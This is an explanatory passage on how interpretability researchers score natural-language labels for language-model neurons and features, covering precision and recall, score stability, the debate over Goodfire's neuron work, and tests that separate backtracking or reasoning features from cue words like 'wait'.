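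Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on cats and dogs. The label "animal" has perfect recall, because every cat and dog is an animal, and the label "dog" has perfect precision, but only "pet" scores perfectly on both.

Of the standard tests, detection and simulation mostly measure recall, because random passages rarely contain the near misses that would expose a broad label. If none of the test passages has "stop" without "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" gets a perfect score. Generation measures precision, since every new passage fits the label, but it cannot reveal other places where the feature fires. It can also miss a broad label if the writing model always chooses typical examples. For example, a model asked to write passages that list alternatives will probably use "Alternatively"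 in many of them, so a feature that detects only that word will fire.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) shows that labels with high simulation scores can still be quite inaccurate. About 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons, the top 0.6%, had GPT-4 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of them. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them in sentences. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the text fit the label.

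Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, a higher simulation score did not mean a more accurate label, as the correlation between the two was −0.1.

The researchers trace the gap to how OpenAI chose its test passages. Each simulation score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If "2001" appears in 0.1% of passages, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score even though its precision is only 0.5.

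### Rare behaviours and balanced tests

Researchers often want to use a feature to detect a behaviour. The roles are then reversed, so the feature's firings are the predictions and human annotations are the correct answers. Precision is the share of firings that fall on the behaviour, and recall is the share of the behaviour on which the feature fires.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 sentences list alternatives. A feature fires on 400 sentences, and 160 of those list alternatives.

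| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists alternatives | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Does not | 240 | 9,560 | 9,800 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Recall is 160/200, or 80%, but precision is only 160/400, or 40%, so most of the flagged sentences do not list alternatives. The low precision would not show up in a balanced test. On 100 sentences that list alternatives and 100 that don't, the feature would correctly classify about 80 of the first group and about 98 of the second, for an accuracy of about 89%.

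The difference comes from the base rate, which is how common the behaviour is. The feature fires wrongly on only 2.4% of ordinary sentences, but ordinary sentences outnumber the others by 49 to 1. If $r$ is recall, $q$ is the rate of wrong firings and $\pi$ is the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

The same feature would have a precision of 89% if the base rate were 20% instead of 2%. A balanced test fixes the base rate at 50%, which is far above the rate of any of these behaviours in most traces. Researchers should therefore report precision on unselected text, or calculate it from $r$, $q$ and a measured base rate.

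Standard detection also uses a balanced test, but it balances passages by whether the feature fires, which hides a different fault. Suppose a narrow feature fires on only 20 of the 10,000 sentences, and all 20 list alternatives. The table compares this feature with the broad one above, assuming a scorer that applies the label "alternative enumeration" perfectly and enough text in the same proportions to fill each test.

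| | Broad feature (400 firings, 160 right) | Narrow feature (20 firings, all right) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision as a detector | 40% | 100% |
| Recall as a detector | 80% | 10% |
| Accuracy, balanced by behaviour | 89% | 55% |
| Accuracy, balanced by firing (detection) | 70% | 99% |

The narrow feature gets a nearly perfect detection score, even though it misses nine tenths of the behaviour, because every sentence that fires it fits the label and only 180 of the 9,980 silent sentences do. If the "Alternatively," feature fires only on that word, it is also narrow, and the label "alternative enumeration" would get a nearly perfect detection score too. Random negatives will not expose this fault, so the test needs sentences that list alternatives without using the word.

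### Testing at every strength

The firing passages in a test should cover the whole range of activation strengths. Paulo and colleagues sort them into ten equal groups by activation strength and draw ten passages from each. They found that labels written from only the strongest passages were concise and good at rejecting passages that didn't fire the feature, but missed more of the weaker firings than labels written from the whole range did. A test limited to strong passages would not have shown this. However, labels written from the whole range can become too vague to be useful.

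Bricken and colleagues noticed that neurons look more uniform in their strongest activations than in weaker ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds that, in their strongest activations, neurons can be as uniform as the features of transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate one of a model's layers. Because a label may be accurate only at some activation strengths, a separate score for each range of strengths is more useful than one average.

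### How stable the scores are

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether these scores stay the same when researchers change details that should not matter. They scored about 250 features at a time on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used detection, fuzzing, simulation and purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on passages that fit the label. Their main statistic, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score, and the researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. The table gives the results for Apertus-8B.

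| What the researchers changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Text collection | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Random draw of passages | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. With a new random sample of passages from the same collection (bottom row), the scores of individual features changed almost completely. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. The averages over all features hardly moved, so a published average can be sound even when the score for any one label is mostly luck. Some differences between collections may be legitimate, because a feature can be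 specific to one kind of text, but scores also differed between two general web collections.

These results concern consistency and do not show whether the scores measure the right thing. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined four public scoring systems and found clues in three of them that let a simple rule do well without the label. In fuzzing data from Neuronpedia, a public library of features and labels, a rule that checked only whether the middle token was marked beat language models that were given the labels. Fuzzing agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' test, but a high fuzzing score is weak support for a label because of this shortcut and the instability of fuzzing scores.

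Labels that people would reject can also score highly. *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes a manual check of the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 dictionary, with labels from the standard software for detection and fuzzing. The researchers found faults in 38% of the labels. Some were too broad or too narrow, and some described the input when the feature was about the output. They then built an agent that could test its own hypotheses and steer the model. On the usual measures, its labels scored as well as the standard ones, but no better.

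### Goodfire's neurons

These tests have recently been applied to neurons, which researchers had largely abandoned in favour of sparse autoencoders. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that abandoning neurons was a mistake. Cammarata wrote that most neurons have one main meaning with related offshoots, such as a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

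Cammarata cautions that the figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of the neuron's apparently unrelated activations turned out to predict that "boat" would come next, which the labelling tool had missed because it used only earlier text.

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few small networks, called experts, instead of one large one. The researchers described three ways neurons could have proved unusable. They might have no identifiable job of their own, respond strongly to inputs that no short description covers, or be hard to describe precisely enough to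 predict their behaviour.

The researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations at each step, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons have most of their effect at extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The researchers also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its firings into modes by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One exception was a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes.

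For the third, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model used the descriptions in three of the tests above:

- In detection, it predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, against random text.
- In simulation, it predicted the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers ablated the neuron, put the predicted values in its place, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions disappeared. The simulated values recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored, in the range where activations are high.
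- In input synthesis, it wrote text that fired neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative because the test gives most weight to errors at the tokens where the model depends on the neuron, whereas a correlation treats all errors alike. The input synthesis result is also good evidence, since a wrong description would be unlikely to produce record activations, but it shows only that the description covers one thing that strongly activates the neuron.

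The 95% is less impressive than it looks because random text is easy to rule out. A random passage rarely mentions Colorado, so the labels "Colorado", "the western United States" and "American place names" would all separate Colorado passages from random ones, and the test would not show which label is right. Most of the passages that the judge flagged could also be wrong. If the 5% of errors were spread evenly over both kinds of passage, and the neuron fired strongly in 2% of ordinary passages, only about 28% of the flagged passages would really fire it. For a behaviour such as backtracking, other sentences from the same trace would again be a fairer comparison.

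testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, made a similar objection in a post on the forum LessWrong four days later. The post praises the work but argues that everything depends on which texts the researchers used. It proposes harder ones, including nonsense, jailbreak prompts and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a simple baseline, namely whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The same baseline would suit a "backtracking" feature, which should beat a reader who sees only the trace.

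inneratom-ai (2026) questioned the first result in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons 23 open models need if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left one always-active expert out of the ablation. With it included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. These measurements don't test whether the descriptions are accurate, and inneratom-ai has promised a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

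Reactions to the October essay had already been divided. Those that Zvi Mowshowitz collected on the blog thezvi ranged from an OpenAI employee's "major moment in scientific history" to interpretability researchers who considered the work merely fine. Mowshowitz called it an important contribution but noted that its 90% figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that was OpenAI's most generous figure in 2023, because the models and the standards both differ. Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. This estimate is for the same model as the 1.7% figure, but "one main meaning" is still a looser standard than an automatic score.

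According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still respond to unrelated things. He also worries about completeness, because understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding the rest. This is the problem of recall again, and random passages are a poor way to find what a label leaves out.

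*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project by Shone and Dunlap (2026) in Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports studying neurons. They examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when a prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John", and this omission would not lower the description's score under detection, fuzzing or simulation, because they only check predictions about firing.

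## Telling the behaviour from the words that mark it

Only passages where "wait" appears without a correction, or a correction appears without "wait", can distinguish a feature for backtracking from a feature for the word. Random test passages rarely include either kind. Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026) used similar passages to test features with the broader label "reasoning", and none of the features that went through all their tests kept the label.

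By their standard, a genuine reasoning feature must fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text, stay inactive on ordinary text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and still fire when the reasoning is paraphrased. Ranking features by Cohen's d supplied up to 100 candidates at a time that seemed to meet the first criterion. They tested each of the other two with an experiment.

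The study covers 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer, a set of traces and a ranking method. The 14 main configurations use seven layers, each with mathematics traces and with traces about general questions. Three of the layers are from Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, three are from Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, and one is layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, used with Galichin and colleagues' dictionary. Six more configurations cover Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models, and the last two repeat one Gemma 3 configuration with other ranking statistics.

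### Inserting a few words

For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly in the traces, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token text. If a feature's top tokens were "Wait", "Hmm" and "But", a sentence about gardening might become "Wait Hmm But the roses need pruning in March". They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, including scattering them, replacing random words with them, and adding them along with the words that usually come before them.

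They then used Cohen's d to compare the feature's highest strength in each of 500 altered texts with its highest strength in each of 500 unaltered ones, and kept the largest of the eight effects. Adding up their results for the 14 main configurations gives 1,400 tests, although some features appear in more than one list.

| Traces | Large effect (d of 0.8 or more) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
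|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 348 | 75 | 122 | 155 |
| General questions | 266 | 92 | 133 | 209 |
| Both | 614 (44%) | 167 (12%) | 255 (18%) | 364 (26%) |

The study's main claim is that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to inserted words across the 14 main configurations, counting small effects. For large effects alone, the range is 23% to 66%. In Galichin and colleagues' dictionary, 77 of the 100 candidates from mathematics traces responded to some degree, 46 of them strongly.

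A feature that responds to inserted words may also respond to something else. For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on mathematics, Ma and colleagues report an average feature strength of 416.5 on ordinary text, 549.8 after a few words were inserted, and 558.3 on reasoning text. The insertions closed 94% of the gap, and the researchers conclude that a few words can reproduce the strengths seen on real reasoning. But a few very strong features dominate these averages. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so by that measure the insertions closed only about 36% of the gap. Of the 14 main configurations, this one had the largest share of unresponsive features, so the inserted words probably explain more in the others.

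The comparison also lacks a control with three random words added to the text. Prepending the tokens worked best for about 70% of features in the same configuration, and some of the rise could come from having out-of-place words at the start of a text.

### Counterexamples from a language model

Ma and colleagues ran a harder test on the features that barely responded to inserted words. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, each feature's top tokens and some of the passages that activated it most strongly, and asked it to guess what the feature detects. In each round, Gemini wrote five passages that fit the guess but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning passages that activated the feature most strongly.

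A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's peak activation on it was more than half its highest peak on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as one if the peak stayed below a twentieth of that highest peak. The search stopped after ten rounds, or sooner if Gemini had found three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then gave a verdict based on all the evidence.

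Gemini judged none of the 248 features tested in the main configurations to be genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. None of the 126 features tested in the remaining configurations qualified either. A typical case is feature 4010 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, which fires on the word "I" in "First, I need to". It fired just as strongly in a text about wiping a table as in a plan for solving a word problem. It did not fire when Gemini reworded a problem about marbles to begin "Start by noting the 7 marbles".

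Ten rounds of deliberate attacks would probably also defeat a fairly good feature. Over 50 attempts of each kind, a feature that behaves correctly on 90% of passages of either kind would have about a 79% chance of making at least three mistakes of each kind. But most features failed much faster. Of the 153 features whose rounds the researchers tallied, 115 failed within one or two, and the 90% feature would have had about a 0.5% chance of failing so quickly. The features were therefore poor detectors of whatever Gemini counted as reasoning.

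Gemini's judgements of what counts as reasoning are open to dispute, though. One passage it labelled "non-reasoning" describes someone working out which board of a bookshelf is the bottom one by looking for drilled holes, which most people would call reasoning. One of its paraphrases replaced a plan for considering the ethical issues in AI with a flat statement about where ethical risks arise, which removed the planning as well as the wording. A feature for planning one's next step in the first person would correctly fire on the bookshelf passage and not on the flat statement. Gemini's description of the feature that fired on the bookshelf passage is close to this. The test gives good grounds for rejecting the label "reasoning" for these features, but a narrower label could still be right.

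The small steering experiment brought no gains and adds little evidence. Ma and colleagues write in their summary for the general public that changing such features has little effect on benchmark performance. But with one feature amplified, the model scored 13.6% on graduate-level science questions, which is worse than guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Ma and colleagues tested only one strength, twice the feature's maximum, and they say that steering results don't reliably show whether a feature encodes reasoning.

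### A theorem about sparsity

Ma and colleagues put their argument that the sparsity penalty favours cue detectors into a theorem. Let the cue have size $a$, and let the part that varies with the phrasing have overall size $b$, spread at random over $n$ other directions. The energy of the varied part is the sum of its squared components, and the amount that survives the penalty's cut of $\lambda/2$ per component is on average at most

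$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

Here $u$ is the cut-off $\lambda/2$ divided by the typical size of one component, $b/\sqrt{n}$. As $n$ grows, the same energy is spread over more and smaller components, and fewer of them exceed the cut-off.

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and both parts of size 1, the cue shrinks to 0.9 and keeps 0.81 of its energy however large $n$ is. The varied part loses almost all of its energy in high dimensions. The last column uses an exact formula from the proof, which gives lower values than the bound.

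| Directions in the varied part | Typical component | $u$ | Upper bound on surviving energy | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

Many dictionaries use a fixed number of active features, $K$, instead of a penalty, and the researchers prove a similar bound for these. The share of the varied part that survives is at most

$$\frac{K}{n}\,\bigl(2\ln(2n)+2\bigr)$$

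With 10 active features and 900 directions, the bound is about 19%. But Galichin and colleagues' dictionary has about 86 features active on an average token. If a dictionary of this other type also had 86, the bound would exceed 100%, and so rule out nothing, unless the varied part had more than 1,500 directions.

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the varied part has nothing in common from one occasion to the next. If every correction, however worded, moved the activation some distance along one shared direction, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and the penalty would preserve it in the same way. The theorem therefore explains why a dictionary would miss a behaviour with no shared direction, but whether backtracking has one is the point in dispute. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary already contains exactly the right perpendicular directions, so it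 does not describe how a real dictionary learns them. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

### How far the null result reaches

The experiments do not test backtracking features within traces, because the selection rules almost certainly exclude them. Ma and colleagues required a Cohen's d of at least 0.3 and an AUROC of at least 0.6. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one reasoning piece and one piece of ordinary text, in which the reasoning piece scores higher, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even if ties count as half, a feature that never fires on ordinary text must fire on at least 20% of the reasoning pieces to reach 0.6. Judging by Ward and colleagues' figures, at most about 7% of 64-token pieces contain any backtracking, so a perfect backtracking detector would score at most about 0.535 and would not become a candidate.

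The short texts make this worse. The researchers describe them as both chunked and truncated to 64 tokens. If they kept only the opening of each trace, the candidates would mostly be features for how traces begin. The published examples fit that reading, since they are full of phrases such as "First, I need to". A 64-token piece also often leaves out the claim that a correction revises, so even a perfect feature for reconsidering might have nothing to detect.

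Scoring each text by a feature's highest strength gives a brief spike as much weight as sustained activity. Suppose a feature has strength 5 on 30 tokens of a passage that reconsiders an answer, and strength 5 on a single token of a web page. The maximum is 5 for both, so the feature does not appear to distinguish them, although its average over 64 tokens is 2.3 for the passage and 0.08 for the web page. Using the maximum also makes word insertion more likely to succeed, because a strong response to a single inserted token is enough.

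The two sets of traces also produced quite different candidates. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics were also in the top 100 for general questions. A general reasoning feature should appear in both lists, so most candidates looked doubtful even before they were tested.

Ma and colleagues write that their results do not rule out information spread across many features, or single features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning. They recommend treating a difference in activation between two sets of texts as a hypothesis and then trying to disprove it.

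### What probes find in the same activations

Jeong and colleagues looked for such spread-out information by training probes on the model's full activations rather than on chosen features. The probes learned to recognize the eight reasoning operations that GPT-5 had labelled, such as arithmetic and recalling a formula. Each probe compresses activations to 128 dimensions, finds the directions that best separate the operations, and scores new passages along them.

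The researchers trained a classifier on word counts from the same passages to see how much of this the wording alone could explain. They trained another using only each passage's position in the trace. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the eight operations.

| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
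| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

For Qwen3-8B, the word classifier puts about 15% of pairs in the wrong order and the probe about 6%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the activations reflect word order and all the preceding text, while the classifier only uses which words a passage contains. A small language model given the whole trace up to that point would be a fairer baseline. The results also vary by operation. Models tend to use stock phrases when breaking a problem into parts, and word counts recognize this operation about as well as the probe does.

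Jeong and colleagues controlled for wording more directly by listing the words most typical of each operation and testing the probe only on passages that contained another operation's typical words. Its AUROC was 0.919 for Qwen3-8B, slightly below the overall figure, and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. These passages can still contain words typical of their own operation, so the test shows that the probe usually works despite misleading words, but not that it works independently of wording.

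In another test, they compared each passage with two others, one that used similar words for a different operation and one that used different words for the same operation. The probe typically gave closer scores to the passages that shared an operation. This held for all eight operations, though the evidence was clear for only five and weaker for recall, algebra and arithmetic.

The most relevant result for cue words comes from comparing the same word in passages with different operations. The researchers followed the activations of common words such as "so", "that" and "the" through the layers of Qwen3-8B. The activations for the two operations were mixed together in the early layers and gradually separated in the middle and later layers. When the researchers stopped the first token of a passage from drawing on the 30 tokens before it, its score for the right operation fell. So the activation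 at a word depends partly on the kind of reasoning around it, which suggests that a "wait" that corrects something could have a different activation from one that doesn't.

These results also bear on the theorem. The average AUROC for Qwen3-8B was still 0.908 with only 8 dimensions, chosen without using the labels. So at least part of what distinguishes these operations lies along a few stable directions, which a sparsity penalty would not remove. Some of those directions may reflect surface properties such as the density of numbers, although the probe still reached 0.917 on a small sample of 49 passages that were all full of digits and formulas.

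However, the eight operations do not include backtracking, which Jeong and colleagues describe as a behaviour that may span several steps, while their operations are local. They also did not test whether the model uses the information their probes detect. The probes work almost as well on steps with factual errors as on correct ones (AUROC 0.955 against 0.971), so they track the kind of step but give little indication of whether it succeeds. A backtracking probe might similarly detect that a model is reopening an answer without showing whether the new answer is better.

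### Information that no single feature carries

A probe can detect a behaviour that no single feature detects well, because it combines weak evidence from many features. Suppose each of 100 features fires on 30% of backtracking sentences and 20% of other sentences, independently of the rest. One feature alone has an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. But on average about 30 features fire on a backtracking sentence and about 20 on other sentences, with a standard deviation of four or five, so classifying sentences by the number of active features gives an AUROC of about 0.95. Real features are not independent, so the gain would be smaller.

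The name "backtracking" would fit the combination of the 100 features, which a probe expresses as a direction or a weighted sum, but not any single feature. Ablating any one of them would have little effect. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses the term feature family for several features that tend to fire together and may represent different aspects of one concept. The parts of a split feature, by contrast, rarely fire together.

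The results of Ma and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Jeong and colleagues. Ma's group started with features chosen to separate reasoning from web text and found that no single one tracks reasoning. Jeong's group found that full activations distinguish kinds of reasoning better than word counts do. Neither group looked for backtracking within traces.

### Steering one feature at one token

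In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give evidence that a single feature can have a large effect. They compared a model's activations under a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt asking for the answer without explanation. From the features that differed most at the first step of writing, they kept those that improved accuracy when amplified. They then amplified these features at the first step only, while the prompt still asked for a direct answer. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems.

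| Model | Features amplified | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with steering | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1 | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 10 | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 10 | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

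Amplifying randomly chosen features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an average of only 26.1%, so the effect is specific to the chosen feature. The gains did not extend to graduate-level science questions, where step-by-step prompts did not help these models either.

He and colleagues also tested whether the feature responds to reasoning phrases. They asked the model to restate each problem using words such as "First", "Next" and "Therefore", without doing any reasoning. This prompt activated the feature less than the direct prompt did, while prompts such as "Think carefully" activated it much more. In Qwen3-4B, subtracting the contributions of 25 such features under step-by-step prompts cut accuracy on school mathematics from 61.1% to 12.1%, though the answers did not get shorter. However, the researchers report a comparison with random features only for amplification, and removing 25 features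 throughout the text could damage more than reasoning.

Amplifying the feature may raise accuracy by changing a single word. Without steering, the Llama model's most likely first tokens were numbers and symbols such as "16" and "$", but with steering the most likely was "Let", which often opens a worked solution. A model that has written "Let" will usually go on to write out the working, which is what raises accuracy on these problems. To test this, researchers could force the model to begin with "Let" without steering and see how much of the accuracy gain remains.

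The feature is also a poor detector of reasoning. Across 200 problems, its peak activation during the first 20 steps correlated only weakly with the type of prompt (0.14, or about 2% of the variation) and was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. It would fail the criterion of firing reliably on reasoning, although amplifying it makes the model reason in writing. He and colleagues describe it as a trigger for a reasoning mode, which is reasonable if the label is meant to describe an effect. Calling it a "reasoning feature" would wrongly suggest that its strength shows when a model is reasoning.

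### Look-alikes that are not words

Controlling for vocabulary doesn't remove every confound. Nagilla and colleagues found that features meant to separate good reasoning from bad had mostly separated finished answers from unfinished ones, which they call the solution-completeness confound. When they deleted digits and answer-related words, a classifier based on words and phrases still had an AUROC of about 0.83, almost the same as before. The two groups also differed in form, since the good answers were typically longer and all of them closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 83% of the bad ones.

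Inserting a few words into ordinary text would not reveal this kind of confound, because no particular word causes it. Comparing traces with and without backtracking could have the same fault, because a trace that revises its answer is likely to be longer and may hit a length limit before it finishes. Comparing sentences from the same trace avoids differences in overall length, but backtracking sentences may still come later than others. Researchers should therefore also match sentences for position, which alone predicted the operation with an AUROC above 0.7 in Jeong and colleagues' study.

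Nagilla and colleagues also note that they did not train the same kind of dictionary on unfiltered answers from the same source as a control. For a backtracking feature, the equivalent control would be a dictionary trained on reasoning traces that were not selected for backtracking.

### Crossing the word with the behaviour

A more direct way to separate the word from the behaviour is to vary them independently. This takes four groups of sentences, with each sentence preceded by the earlier text from its trace. The table gives an example from each group for the counting problem, with invented average strengths for one feature.

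| | "Wait" present | "Wait" absent |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracks | "Wait, 12 is divisible by both, so the least common multiple is 12." **8.0** | "The number 12 is also divisible by both, so the least common multiple is 12." **1.5** |
| Does not backtrack | "Wait, 24 is a multiple of 8 as well." **7.0** | "That gives 24, 48, 72 and 96." **0.2** |

The effect of the word is the average with it minus the average without it, and the effect of the behaviour is calculated in the same way:

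$$\text{word} = \frac{8.0+7.0}{2}-\frac{1.5+0.2}{2} = 6.65, \qquad \text{behaviour} = \frac{8.0+1.5}{2}-\frac{7.0+0.2}{2} = 1.15$$

This feature should be named after the word. A search that compared typical backtracking sentences with ordinary ones would mostly compare the 8.0 with the 0.2 and find a difference of 7.8. That difference is always the sum of the two effects, so it cannot show how much comes from each. Three quite different features could all produce it:

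| Feature | Backtracks, with "wait" | Backtracks, without "wait" | "Wait" only | Neither | Effect of word | Effect of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the word | 8.0 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 6.65 | 1.15 |
| Mostly the behaviour | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 6.65 |
| Only the two together | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

In the last row, the two effects are equal, but the feature does not respond much to either the word or the behaviour alone. An accurate label would be "'wait' when it introduces a correction". The two averages do not show this, so researchers should report all four groups.

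In this design, the earlier tests measure the effect of the word. One inserts "wait" into ordinary text and compares the 0.2 with the 7.0, and the other paraphrases a correction and compares the 8.0 with the 1.5. Ma and colleagues found at least a small effect of inserted words in about three quarters of their main tests. To measure the effect of the behaviour, researchers must hold the words constant and change what the sentence does, as Jeong and colleagues did with identical tokens in different operations. A feature can respond to both the word and the behaviour, so a large effect of the word does not rule out an effect of the behaviour.

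A statistically clear effect may be too small to justify naming a feature after it. Suppose each group has 50 sentences and strengths within a group have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of each effect is then 2/√50, or about 0.28, and the behaviour effect of 1.15 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.7. The feature therefore carries some information about backtracking that a probe could use, but "wait" is a much better label.

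Examples of backtracking without "wait" are the hardest to collect. At the rates Ward and colleagues found, finding 100 would mean checking about 14,000 random sentences. For "wait" without backtracking, reading about 600 hits from a text search should be enough.

Researchers should average the feature's strength over the tokens of the correction itself, such as "so the least common multiple is 12", because sentences without "wait" have no comparable token to measure. A feature that fires only on "wait" will be weak on those tokens in all four groups. Researchers should therefore report the strength at the cue separately, since this word detector would otherwise look inactive.

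## Backtracking: testing a name by steering and ablation

Comparing sentences with and without "wait" can show what makes a feature fire. The name "backtracking" also implies something about what the feature does. Steering and ablation can test this, since it cannot be established by reading passages.

### Adding a direction

Steering replaces the activation $a$ at a chosen layer with

$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

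where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ should produce more of the behaviour and a negative one less. Researchers also choose the layer and the tokens at which to make the change, and a poor choice can hide a real effect or produce a misleading one.

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) chose the layer by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a change without making it. The method multiplies the planned change in the activation by the gradient of some measure of the output, the rate at which that measure responds to small changes. For every layer, they estimated how much their direction would alter the model's next-word probabilities just before a labelled passage. The estimates peaked in the middle layers, and for backtracking they chose layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter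 Llama model and layers 17 and 29 of two Qwen models. The Llama model's first layers also scored highly, but they excluded those layers because the directions there closely resembled the model's vectors for single input words. They averaged the size of the effects and ignored the sign, so a high score means that a direction has a large estimated effect at that layer, whether or not it promotes backtracking.

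Ward and colleagues tried all 32 layers of the same Llama model and got the most cue words from directions taken around layer 10. Directions from later layers pointed more towards the words "wait" and "but" but were less effective for steering. This is some evidence that the layer-10 direction does more than promote a word.

A direction also depends on which tokens it is computed from. *ReflCtrl* (2025) computes a reflection direction from the first token of each reasoning step. Many reflective steps begin with "Wait", so this direction may mostly encode that word. Ward and colleagues avoided this by using tokens from the start of the preceding sentence. Steering with the resulting direction produced more cue words than steering with one computed at the backtrack itself.

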